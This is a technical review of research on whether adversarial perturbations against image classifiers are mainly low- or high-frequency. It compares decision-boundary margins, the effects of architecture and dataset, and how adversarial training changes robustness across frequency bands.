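In an experiment on artificial data, a network could separate two classes using either of two directions. Along one, a single cut separated the classes, but the gap between them was small. Along the other, the classes alternated in widely spaced stripes. With a gap parameter below 0.2, the network used the stripes and was almost insensitive to the direction with the single cut. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the single cut. It classified every test point correctly in both cases.

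The size of a feature therefore seems to matter as well as its usefulness, and the experiments on real images cannot separate the two. Natural images vary most at low frequencies. Swapping the frequencies moves this variation along with the class information, and stripping removes both. A useful control would exchange the high-frequency parts of training images at random between classes, which would keep the variation but remove its relationship to the label. If the margins at high frequencies still grew, the case for class information would be much stronger.

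In theory, a network can remain sensitive in directions where the data are empty. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers data confined to a linear subspace, as the stripped images are. It proves that a simple two-layer network keeps a large gradient at right angles to the data and that, under certain assumptions, moving along one such direction can change the network's label for any data point. This is probably because gradient descent changes the first layer's weights only along combinations of training inputs, so the random starting weights in the empty directions remain. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, including these, so the insensitivity they found may depend on that setting.

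The diagonal blocks also miss some patterns. Each block contains waves with similar frequencies on both axes, which excludes patterns such as fine vertical stripes, which vary quickly across the picture and not at all down it. On ImageNet, the 14 diagonal blocks cover only 7% of the coefficients. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the same trend when they measured a grid that included off-diagonal blocks and covered about a third of the ImageNet coefficients and nearly all of those for the smaller images. Even in this grid, a feature that combines many frequencies, such as a sharp edge in one place, would be split among blocks, and measuring any single block would not show how close the boundary is along that feature.

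Finally, DeepFool may overestimate the margins, because it stops at the first change of label and doesn't try to shorten the perturbation. In the tests of Cinà and colleagues, two implementations of DeepFool scored 41% and 32% under the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, against 93% for the best attack. But those scores are averages over five networks, four of them defended, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say that stronger attacks generally find very similar perturbations. If DeepFool overestimated the margins by the same factor in every band, the ratios between them would still be correct. However, its flat approximation is probably worst where the boundary is far away, which could exaggerate the contrast between low and high frequencies.

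### A near boundary is not the nearest boundary

Even if a typical low-frequency direction reaches the decision boundary sooner than a typical high-frequency direction, the nearest boundary point may not lie in a low-frequency direction, because there are so many more high-frequency directions. People often confuse the typical distance to the boundary with the shortest distance.

Take a flat boundary in 100 dimensions, 10 of them low-frequency and 90 high-frequency. Let each low-frequency direction hold 4 units of the squared gradient and each high-frequency direction 1 unit, for a total of 130. The distances to the boundary, in multiples of the full margin, are then:

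| Where the attacker may move | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| One low-frequency direction | 5.7 |
| One high-frequency direction | 11.4 |
| All 10 low-frequency directions | 1.8 |
| Any 10 high-frequency directions | 3.6 |
| All 90 high-frequency directions | 1.2 |
| Anywhere | 1 |

The decision boundary is half as far away along a single low-frequency direction as along a single high-frequency one, and the same ratio holds between blocks with equal numbers of directions. Yet the shortest perturbation overall has only 40/130, or 31%, of its squared length at low frequencies, and an attacker limited to the high frequencies would need a shorter perturbation than one limited to the low frequencies.

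Low-frequency directions are better than average if α, the share of the gradient they capture, exceeds m/d, their share of the dimensions. The nearest boundary point is mostly low-frequency only if α exceeds one half. At r = 1/8 on ImageNet, m/d is about 0.016, so any α between 0.016 and 0.5 meets the first condition but not the second. The earlier estimate of 0.40 is in that range, though it is probably too high.

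Blocks of equal size can therefore support the claim about typical directions, but not the claim about the nearest point. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues need only the first claim when they use their margins to explain why low-frequency attacks take fewer queries.

The nearest boundary point may also not be much closer than many others. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the closest boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. They also sampled random directions between these axes and found the boundary fairly close there too. However, they excluded boundary points with impossible pixel values, which removed up to 60% of the samples for a normally trained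 network.

Flat boundaries can't produce this result. With a single rival class, every direction perpendicular to the gradient runs parallel to the flat boundary. CIFAR-10 has nine rival classes, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine perpendicular directions, and the rest must come from curvature. The flat-boundary model can still describe how the first few directions compare, but it underestimates how many directions lead out of the correct class at nearly the same distance. Paiton and colleagues did not sort their 50 directions by frequency, so the smooth ones could come early or late in the sequence.

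## Why do other studies find that adversarial examples are high-frequency?

Many papers describe adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise, which seems to contradict the success of low-frequency attacks. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against ordinary convolutional networks were mostly high-frequency. Maiya and colleagues think the idea spread because people can't see the perturbations and because defences that blur or compress the image seemed to work at first. Most of those early tests used CIFAR-10.

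The findings conflict partly because there are far more high-frequency directions than low-frequency ones. The shortest adversarial perturbation can therefore be mostly high-frequency, even when the gradient has a larger component along a typical low-frequency direction than along a typical high-frequency one.

Summing a spectrum's power in rings can strengthen this impression. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) does this with the Fourier transform of a network's gradient, using rings around zero frequency. A ring of radius 100 contains about ten times as many coefficients as a ring of radius 10, so a gradient with equal power at every frequency would seem to peak at high frequencies. This may be why the paper finds CIFAR-10 networks most sensitive to high frequencies, while Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found nearly even margins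 across frequency blocks of equal size.

Spectra differ between architectures on the same dataset, and between datasets with images of the same size, so counting can't be the whole explanation. Some researchers attribute these differences to convolution and others to the data.

### The argument from local convolutions

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) bases its explanation on the implicit bias of gradient training. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways. Implicit bias is the tendency of training to reach some of these solutions rather than others, even though the loss does not favor them.

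They build on a theorem that Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 for linear networks, which have no non-linear steps and so reduce to a single set of weights β. If the convolution filters are as wide as the image, training a network of L layers favours solutions with a small value of

$$\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_{2/L} = \Big(\sum_k |\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2}$$

where β̂ is the Fourier transform of β. With two layers, this is the sum of the absolute values. One wave of strength 1 then costs 1, while two waves of strength 0.71, which have the same combined ℓ2 length, cost 1.41. With four layers they cost 2.83. Training therefore prefers weights made of few frequencies, and more strongly in deeper networks. In a fully connected linear network, the cost is the ordinary ℓ2 norm at any depth, so it has no such preference.

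The theorem doesn't determine whether the few frequencies will be low or high. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute the preference for high ones to the narrow filters of practical networks, often 3 × 3 pixels. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a filter confined to a few pixels can't be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. In a row of 32 pixels, for example, a three-pixel filter can completely block at most two of the 32 frequencies. Even a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels has about 8% of its energy in the upper half of the spectrum.

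This argument shows only that narrow filters spread their energy across frequencies, not that they concentrate it at high ones. The same principle would also prevent a narrow filter from containing only high frequencies. Stacking layers doesn't necessarily shift energy to higher frequencies either. The spectrum of a stack is the product of its filters' spectra, so two averaging filters in succession leave less than 1% of the energy in the upper half of the frequency range. This contradicts the assumption in the paper's proof that the low-frequency share of a stack's energy can't exceed the product of its layers' shares.

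Narrow filters make high-frequency features easy to represent, and experiments suggest that networks trained with such filters do learn them. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear networks on grey CIFAR-10 images with filters from 3 × 3 to 32 × 32 pixels. Networks with smaller filters had a larger share of their learned weights' energy outside the low frequencies, and the difference grew with depth.

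### Testing the preference

Ortega Caro and colleagues also compared four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, in linear and nonlinear versions:

- fully connected networks;
- convolutional networks with filters as wide as the image;
- convolutional networks with narrow filters;
- locally connected networks, which have narrow filters but learn separate weights for each position.

The networks with narrow convolutions had the most high-frequency perturbations. Perturbations for the locally connected networks, especially the deep ones, had less energy at high frequencies, so narrow filters produce the effect only if the network also reuses them across the image.

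A second experiment tested which features the linear networks prefer. Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each class its own faint random pattern, confined to a ring of low, middle or high frequencies, and added it to all the training and test images of that class. A network that uses the pattern can classify the images almost perfectly. Without it, the linear networks reach about 35% to 41%. These are the accuracies with three hidden layers:

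| Linear network | Low-frequency pattern | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| Full-width convolution | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Narrow convolution | 100% | 94% | 98% |

A fully connected linear network could represent a solution that uses the high-frequency pattern, but training didn't find it. With one hidden layer, the narrow convolution reached only 54% on the high-frequency pattern, so depth matters too. The columns are harder to compare because the added patterns had different strengths.

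The corresponding test for nonlinear networks scattered the pattern over about a tenth of all frequencies. It raised accuracy from 49% to 55% in the fully connected network, from 52% to 87% with full-width convolutions and from 57% to 98% with narrow ones. These results support the preference for a few frequencies, but not specifically for high ones. The evidence for high frequencies in nonlinear networks comes from their gradients and perturbations, whose spectra correlate only moderately (0.28 to 0.50).

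On MNIST, the kind of network made no visible difference to the perturbations. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to the digits having no useful high-frequency information, and conclude that the bias depends on an interaction between architecture and data. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reached 98.71% accuracy using only MNIST's higher frequencies, so those frequencies contain useful information. A more accurate explanation is that the low frequencies were easier to use.

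### Attacking one frequency at a time

Evidence that the dataset affects which frequencies work best comes from Maiya and colleagues, who attacked one frequency at a time. With ordinary training, the attacks worked best at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet. The experiments used a ResNet-18 and the 64 frequencies of an 8 × 8 block DCT. Each frequency has the same number of coefficients, so the differences can't come from some frequencies having more coefficients than others.

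These were ℓ∞ attacks, so the sign step added other frequencies to the perturbations. However, the attacked networks' gradients showed the same contrast between datasets, and the contrast persisted under an ℓ2 limit and on a VGG-16.

Maiya and colleagues' lowest band covers a much wider range of frequencies than "low" does in the query attacks. It contains the lowest 16 of the 64 block frequencies, including waves that repeat every three or four pixels, whereas the finest wave at r = 1/8 on ImageNet repeats every 17 pixels. A network can therefore be vulnerable in this band without being especially vulnerable to very smooth perturbations.

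In another experiment, they measured how much networks trained on each dataset rely on different frequencies. They divided the 64 frequencies into four bands, removed a random share of one band from the training images, and tested the trained network on intact images. Removing 90% of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing nearly all of the highest band made little difference except on CIFAR-10.

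Low frequencies are still useful on CIFAR-10, even though the loss was only 2 points. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports the opposite experiment, in which a ResNet-18 trained on only the lowest 16 of 32 Fourier frequencies per axis reached 92.0% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for ordinary training. Either end of the spectrum therefore seems to contain almost enough information to distinguish the ten classes. Training could then produce a network that relies mainly on either end, and a preference built into the architecture can matter most when the data allow several solutions.

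On ImageNet the low band appears much harder to replace. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and losing the same amount of information may reduce accuracy more when there are more classes.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that whether adversarial examples are high-frequency or low-frequency depends on the dataset. Their experiments can't rule out an effect of architecture, because both architectures they tested, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, use narrow convolutions.

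### Could image size explain the difference?

CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so they have only 32 DCT frequencies per axis. A low-frequency attack on ImageNet at r = 1/8 keeps 28 per axis. Measured in waves per picture, the "low" range on ImageNet therefore covers almost the whole spectrum of a CIFAR-10 image. A wave that repeats every 17 pixels on a 224-pixel photograph would repeat every 2.4 pixels if someone shrank the photograph to 32. Networks on the two datasets might therefore respond to features of the same size relative to the object, which count as low-frequency on ImageNet and high-frequency on CIFAR-10.

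When Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet pictures, the sensitivity did not move to higher frequencies, though it should have if this were the whole explanation.

Comparing datasets with images of the same size is an even simpler check. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, both at 32 × 32 pixels. The CIFAR-10 network was most sensitive to high frequencies and the SVHN network to low ones. A ring of a given radius contains the same number of coefficients in both datasets, so that number doesn't explain this difference either.

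CIFAR-100 has photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 and the same image size, but the evidence conflicts on whether the two datasets give similar results. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* filtered perturbations after generating them, then added the remaining frequencies to clean images. At equal bandwidth, the high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10 and the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100. Ortega Caro and colleagues and Krishnamachari and colleagues, however, found CIFAR-100 networks similar to CIFAR-10 networks. Both groups measured which frequencies hold most of the energy in the gradient or perturbation, and these may not be the frequencies that do the most damage.

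Small images limit how precisely these experiments can identify the frequencies at which a classifier is vulnerable. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so it has few low-frequency waves. A "low-frequency" result on this dataset therefore often depends on either a handful of very broad waves or a cutoff high enough to include fairly fine detail.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

If convolution causes the bias, transformers should show less of it. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels, and compared them with a ResNet-18 that they stopped training at about the same accuracy, near 80%. Matching the accuracy mattered because, in a separate experiment, the perturbations against a ResNet-18 became smaller and higher in frequency as it trained.

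The transformers' perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies, and larger patches lowered the frequencies further. A vision transformer still applies the same weights to every patch in its first layer, which amounts to a convolution with a stride equal to the patch size. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations shifted to even lower frequencies.

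The transformers were no safer at the tested ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, where the attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every network. That limit is too large to show whether one network's decision boundary is farther away than another's, but the results do show that moving the perturbations to lower frequencies doesn't remove the vulnerability. The perturbations for the ResNet-18 trained on low-frequency CIFAR-10 images also moved to low frequencies, but its accuracy under attack was only 0.05%.

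Chen and colleagues filtered adversarial images and found a similar contrast between convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. As the filter let more frequencies back in, the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 rose to about 40% before the middle and high frequencies reduced it to zero. The contrast held for four attack methods, so the choice of attack probably doesn't explain it.

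Image size could also affect this comparison. One of the transformers, ViT-B/16, splits images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a CIFAR-10 image at its original size would yield only four. If Chen and colleagues enlarged the images first, as is usual with this network, the image content shifted to lower frequencies relative to the pixel grid, and the useful part of the perturbation may have too.

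Results on ImageNet give less support to the architecture explanation. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while Inception v3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared the spectra of perturbations directly and found that a normally trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but still relied strongly on middle ones. Avoiding convolution therefore doesn't reliably produce a network whose weaknesses are mostly low-frequency.

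### Can both explanations hold?

The most useful comparisons change one factor and keep the others as constant as possible:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on the sensitive frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 or SVHN | ResNet-50, image size | High on CIFAR-10, low on SVHN |
| Low and high frequencies swapped in the images | Dataset, architecture | Largely reversed on MNIST and ImageNet |
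| Narrow filters shared across positions or not | CIFAR-10, filter size | Higher with sharing |
| Filter width | CIFAR-10, depth | Higher with narrower filters |
| Penalty on the gradient's frequencies | Dataset, architecture | Moved to the permitted band |

The data must explain the results in the first two rows, where the architecture didn't change, and the architecture must explain those in the next two, where the data didn't change. Both claims are therefore wrong in their strong forms but compatible in their weaker ones: the data determine which frequencies help to distinguish the classes, and the architecture affects which of those frequencies the model learns to use.

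The last row shows that networks can learn the same data while relying on different frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises gradient power outside a chosen frequency band. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 reached 94.9% accuracy with ordinary training. With the penalty, accuracy fell to 93.5% for the high band, 90.6% for the middle band and 87.1% for the low band. On 25 ImageNet classes, choosing the low band lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, and choosing the high band raised it from 84.6% to 87.3%. Adversarial perturbations against these networks shifted towards the frequencies the networks had become sensitive to.

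The same images and architecture can thus produce accurate networks that are vulnerable in different frequency bands. On CIFAR-10, networks can rely on low frequencies, but they are somewhat less accurate. Ordinary training therefore favors high frequencies because they improve accuracy, in addition to any bias from convolution.

### Large pretrained vision models

Researchers have again described adversarial examples as high-frequency in work on CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with text and can classify an image by comparing it with written class names. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gradients of four CLIP vision transformers on ImageNet and found that middle and high frequencies held 89% to 95% of the gradient's energy.

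Those percentages need to be compared with each band's share of the Fourier coefficients, which is the share of energy expected by chance. The lowest band in Nie and colleagues' band-by-band attacks covers radii from 0 to 30, while the low-pass filter in their defence has a radius of 40. On a 224 × 224 image, these circles contain 5.6% and 10% of the coefficients. For the three models with images of that size, low frequencies held 10% to 11% of the gradient's energy, which is between one and two times the share expected by chance, depending on which circle defines "low".

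The result from a fourth model, which takes 336-pixel images, is consistent with those from the other three. Its low-frequency share was 5.2%, about half that of the equivalent 224-pixel model. A gradient spread nearly evenly across frequencies would produce roughly this drop, because a circle of fixed radius covers only 44% as much of the 336-pixel spectrum, as a proportion, as it does of the 224-pixel one.

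Nie and colleagues also found that low-frequency attacks needed an ℓ∞ budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks at 2/255, which is eight times as large. Under the flat-boundary model, a gradient that is 11% low-frequency and 89% high-frequency would make the low-frequency distance only about 2.8 times as long. CLIP may therefore resist smooth perturbations better than its gradient on the original image suggests. Their theoretical explanation is that the gradient of the attack opposes the gradient of a low-frequency constraint, but it assumes that the strongest perturbations are high-frequency, so it can't show that they are.

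Wani and colleagues found low- and high-frequency attacks almost equally successful on Qwen3-VL-2B, possibly because of their larger perturbation budget. Their budget was 8/255, whereas Nie and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks were most clearly weak below 4/255. Wani and colleagues also found that removing either the low or the high frequencies from clean images could change the model's answer, so the model appears to use both.

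If CLIP's gradient is as even as these shares suggest, restricting a query attack to low frequencies would give a gain of only about 1 to 2, compared with the rough estimate of 26 for a ResNet-50 at r = 1/8. Running the same query attack on CLIP with and without the restriction would test this.

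## Does adversarial training protect a network at low frequencies?

For each batch of training images, standard adversarial training looks for perturbations δ within a size limit ε that make the loss J as large as possible, then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} J\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

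Versions of adversarial training differ in how thoroughly they search for the perturbation δ. Multi-step training takes several gradient steps against the current network. The Inception-ResNet in the 2017 competition defences was trained with ensemble adversarial training, which takes a single gradient step and computes many of its perturbations on other, fixed networks.

Four sets of results on such networks appear to conflict:

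| Source | Training | Perturbations in the test | Images | Result at low frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharma and colleagues | One-step ensemble | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | ImageNet | About as weak as an undefended network |
| Yin and colleagues | Adversarial, or Gaussian noise | Fixed noise, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | Weaker than an undefended network at the very lowest |
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues | Multi-step, ℓ2 | Shortest adversarial, ℓ2 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Larger margins, but with less growth than at high frequencies |
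| Maiya and colleagues | Multi-step or similar, ℓ∞ | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet | More robust on the two ImageNet datasets |

### One-step training on ImageNet

Sharma and colleagues drew their conclusion by comparing the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet with the undefended NasNet. The difference between these two targets almost disappeared when the low-frequency perturbations were generated using other adversarially trained networks.

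The two networks also have different architectures, so a cleanly trained Inception-ResNet would have been a better control. The size limit of 16/255 is another problem, because it allows a perturbation of a 299×299 image to have an ℓ2 norm of up to 32.5. If that is well beyond both networks' margins for most images, the attack will succeed about equally often on both, even if adversarial training has doubled the distance to the boundary.

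In some white-box attacks, the low-frequency mask raised the success rate on the Inception-ResNet, mostly because the unrestricted search was so hard. Training on one-step attacks can make a network hard to attack in one step without moving its decision boundary much farther from the inputs. Ensemble adversarial training is meant to prevent this, but it may not have fully done so here.

Sharma and colleagues did not determine why the weakness remained. Networks might be inherently hard to make robust at low frequencies, or the perturbations used in training might rarely be low-frequency. Multi-step training gives evidence on both explanations.

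### Margins after multi-step training

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the margin in each frequency band again, this time on networks that had trained against ℓ2 attacks of 7 steps, or 20 on ImageNet:

| Network | Training radius (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST | 2 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 76.0% |
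| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.0% | 82.9% | 54.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3 | 76.2% | 57.9% | 35.2% |

Adversarial training increased margins across the spectrum, and increased them most at high frequencies on all three datasets. On MNIST and ImageNet, the high-frequency margins were already the largest, so multiplying every margin by the same factor would also have increased them most. Uniform scaling can't explain the result on CIFAR-10, where the margins were nearly even before adversarial training.

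This result is compatible with the high success rates of attacks on the 2017 defences, even ignoring the difference in training. On a 224-pixel image, an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 24.3, about eight times the radius of 3 used to train the ResNet-50. A network can become much more robust to smooth perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 3 and still fail when the norm is 24.

The perturbations that produced these changes were mostly low-frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues recorded them throughout the training of the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and found hardly any high-frequency content. So multi-step training does expose the network to low-frequency perturbations, at least on this dataset.

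Perturbing one part of the spectrum moves the boundary most in another. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to how sensitive the features a network uses are to the exact position of its training images. In their experiment with artificial data, a small shift along one direction made the network stop using another direction.

A simpler explanation may be that high-frequency perturbations appear too briefly to show up in a measurement made once per epoch. The attack runs against the current network, so if the network started to rely on fine detail, the next perturbations would exploit that detail and training would reduce that reliance.

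These changes can be local. In a further experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a normally trained ResNet-18, replaced 100 of its CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions that kept the correct labels, and trained it a little longer. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbations, but it changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images.

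They also repeated adversarial training on images with low and high frequencies swapped, adjusting the size limits so that the attacker could use the same perturbations as before. On CIFAR-10, the training perturbations became high-frequency and the margins reversed, so the low-frequency concentration depends on the data. But accuracy under attack fell from 54.9% to 42.3% for the DenseNet, so the architecture or training settings seem to suit robust low-frequency features better than robust high-frequency ones.

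### The CIFAR-10 test

Sharma and colleagues also attacked a network with multi-step training, a widely used CIFAR-10 defence. They kept the attack from its training, with 10 iterations and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and restricted it to fewer and fewer DCT frequencies. These are the success rates on 1,000 images:

| Frequencies kept per axis | Share of coefficients | White-box | Transfer from an adversarially trained network | Transfer from a clean network |
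| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 (all) | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Restricting the perturbations to low frequencies made both the white-box attack and transfer from the adversarially trained network less successful. Sharma and colleagues conclude that low-frequency perturbations are a problem only for high-dimensional natural images, because CIFAR-10 images are too small to have a varied spectrum. But the training method changed along with the dataset, so the result could be due to either.

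The decline also doesn't show that the network is robust at low frequencies. White-box attacks normally lose some success when restricted to fewer frequencies, and this loss was surprisingly small. The network misclassifies 12.9% of images without any attack, and the success rates probably include those errors, since perturbations made on a clean network have success rates barely above 12.9%. Subtracting those errors leaves about 42 points of added error for the unrestricted attack and about 14 for the attack limited to 4 frequencies per axis. The limited attack therefore does about a third of the damage with 1.6% of the coefficients, using waves that repeat every 21 pixels or more on a picture 32 pixels wide.

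Under the flat-boundary model, the ℓ2 margin in a random subspace of that size is 8 times as long as in the full space. An attack restricted to that subspace would do about as well as an unrestricted attack with at most an eighth of the budget, so it should fool few images on a network trained against the full budget. The smoothest directions are therefore far more dangerous to this network than typical ones.

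### Why the noise tests look worse

Instead of attacking the networks, Yin and colleagues added one Fourier wave at a time, with a fixed ℓ2 norm of 4, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. After ordinary training, the network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both made it much more robust at high frequencies, but increased its errors at the very lowest frequencies.

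They then used random noise with a norm of 8, confined to a 3 × 3 square of Fourier frequencies around zero. The ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either of the other two networks.

This noise is very large by the standards of adversarial attacks. With a norm of 8, it changes pixel values by at least 37 brightness levels (root mean square). That norm is eight times the training radius that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used on the same dataset.

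The comparison also includes errors that the networks make without added noise. The ordinary network misclassifies 3.7% of clean images, the Gaussian-trained one 6.3% and the adversarially trained one nearly 13%.

Yin and colleagues also report accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with common kinds of damage, averaged over five levels of severity. Fog and changes of contrast are mostly low-frequency, while shot noise (random grain) has much more high-frequency content:

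| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% |

The trade-off is clear for Gaussian noise training. Fog lowers that network's accuracy by 22 points from its clean accuracy, compared with 6 for the ordinary network. The change in contrast lowers it by 37 points, compared with 14. Yin and colleagues found a similar trade-off on ImageNet, where Gaussian noise training reduced accuracy on foggy images from 57.2% to 47.4%.

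The evidence on adversarial training is mixed. The adversarially trained network loses more accuracy than the ordinary network in fog (15 points) but less when the contrast changes (10 points). An earlier study that Yin and colleagues cite found a much larger loss at the most severe level of contrast change, where adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

If the decision boundary is flat, random noise in a subspace of m dimensions needs a norm of about √m times the margin in that subspace to cross the boundary. Training that increases the margin should therefore make noise less harmful too. So on a flat boundary, the conflict with the margin measurements can't be explained by the fact that random noise tests the average case and an attack tests the worst.

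The difference in frequency ranges is a better explanation. The noise in the 3 × 3 square contains at most one full wave across the picture, while the lowest block in the CIFAR-10 margin measurements includes up to three and a half. The margin for the whole block can grow even as the boundary moves closer along the block's few broadest waves, as long as the shortest route to the boundary uses other waves in the block. The boundary's curvature could also matter, because the noise extends far beyond the measured margins.

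### Training on chosen frequencies

Maiya and colleagues also ran their single-frequency attacks on adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet, they used "free" adversarial training, which needs less computation because it repeats each batch several times and updates the weights and the perturbation together. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it reversed the order of how well attacks at different frequencies worked, making low-frequency attacks the most effective.

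They then trained some networks only on perturbations from one of four frequency bands, and others only on a single frequency. The networks became robust at the frequencies they had trained on, including the low ones. Training on middle or high frequencies also protected against a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while training on low frequencies gave narrower protection.

This makes it unlikely that networks are inherently unable to resist low-frequency attacks. But the lowest of the four bands includes waves that repeat every three or four pixels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would work if attacks were limited to the smoothest patterns.

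Maiya and colleagues present this result as a correction to Yin and colleagues, who had trained a network on low-frequency noise with disappointing results, but the two experiments agree on the main point. Yin and colleagues matched their noise to the average strength of fog at each frequency, and the network did become more robust to low-frequency waves. However, it got worse at recognising images in fog, and its accuracy at the highest severity fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Random noise can have the same spectrum as fog without resembling it, because the spectrum leaves out how the waves line up with one another and with the picture. A network can therefore become more robust to one kind of low-frequency change while becoming less robust to another.

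Robustness at low frequencies also costs accuracy. In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues split each training step of size α between the lower and upper halves of the spectrum:

$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla J_{\text{low}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla J_{\text{high}})$$

A larger λ gives more of the step to low frequencies. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, increasing λ made the networks more robust to attack but less accurate on clean images. But at λ = 0.9, robustness on ImageNet fell steeply, probably because training then neglected the moderately high frequencies that the network also uses. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then collapsed as λ increased.

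### What remains after training

Multi-step training therefore seems to move the boundary farther away at low frequencies too, at least as measured by worst-case margins, but it moves the boundary even farther at high frequencies. This would leave the network least protected at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had spectra resembling those of natural images. When Chen and colleagues filtered adversarial images, the low and middle frequencies lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, but ordinary convolutional networks were hardly affected until higher frequencies were restored.

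This fits with evidence that adversarially trained networks recognise objects mainly by their low frequencies. In *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) gradually restored the frequencies of filtered images and found that such a network reached nearly its full accuracy before they added the high frequencies, with or without an attack. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, suggest that a preference for low frequencies is partly responsible for robustness. A classifier that ignores fine detail has to separate the classes by smoother patterns, so the smallest perturbation that fools it will also be smooth, though we can't tell its size from its frequencies.

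Newer work on ImageNet gives less direct evidence. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports that a ViT-B/16 with ordinary training relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained one. The comparison rescales each spectrum to the same maximum, so it can't show which network has the larger margin at any frequency.

Kouni and colleagues attacked defended networks from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers. They compared AutoAttack with an attack that selects Fourier frequencies but doesn't restrict itself to low ones. The table gives the average success of perturbations that they computed on one network and used against another, with ℓ∞ limits of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100:

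| Target networks | AutoAttack | Fourier attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, defended | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 44.4% | 46.0% |

On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack's success rate is 46 points lower on the defended networks, while the Fourier attack's is 28 points lower. Sharma and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ImageNet, where defences reduced the success of unrestricted attacks more than low-frequency ones. On the newer ImageNet networks, the differences are too small to draw much of a conclusion. A more direct test would be to run a low-frequency ℓ2 attack at several budgets on a current robust network and on an ordinary network of the same architecture.

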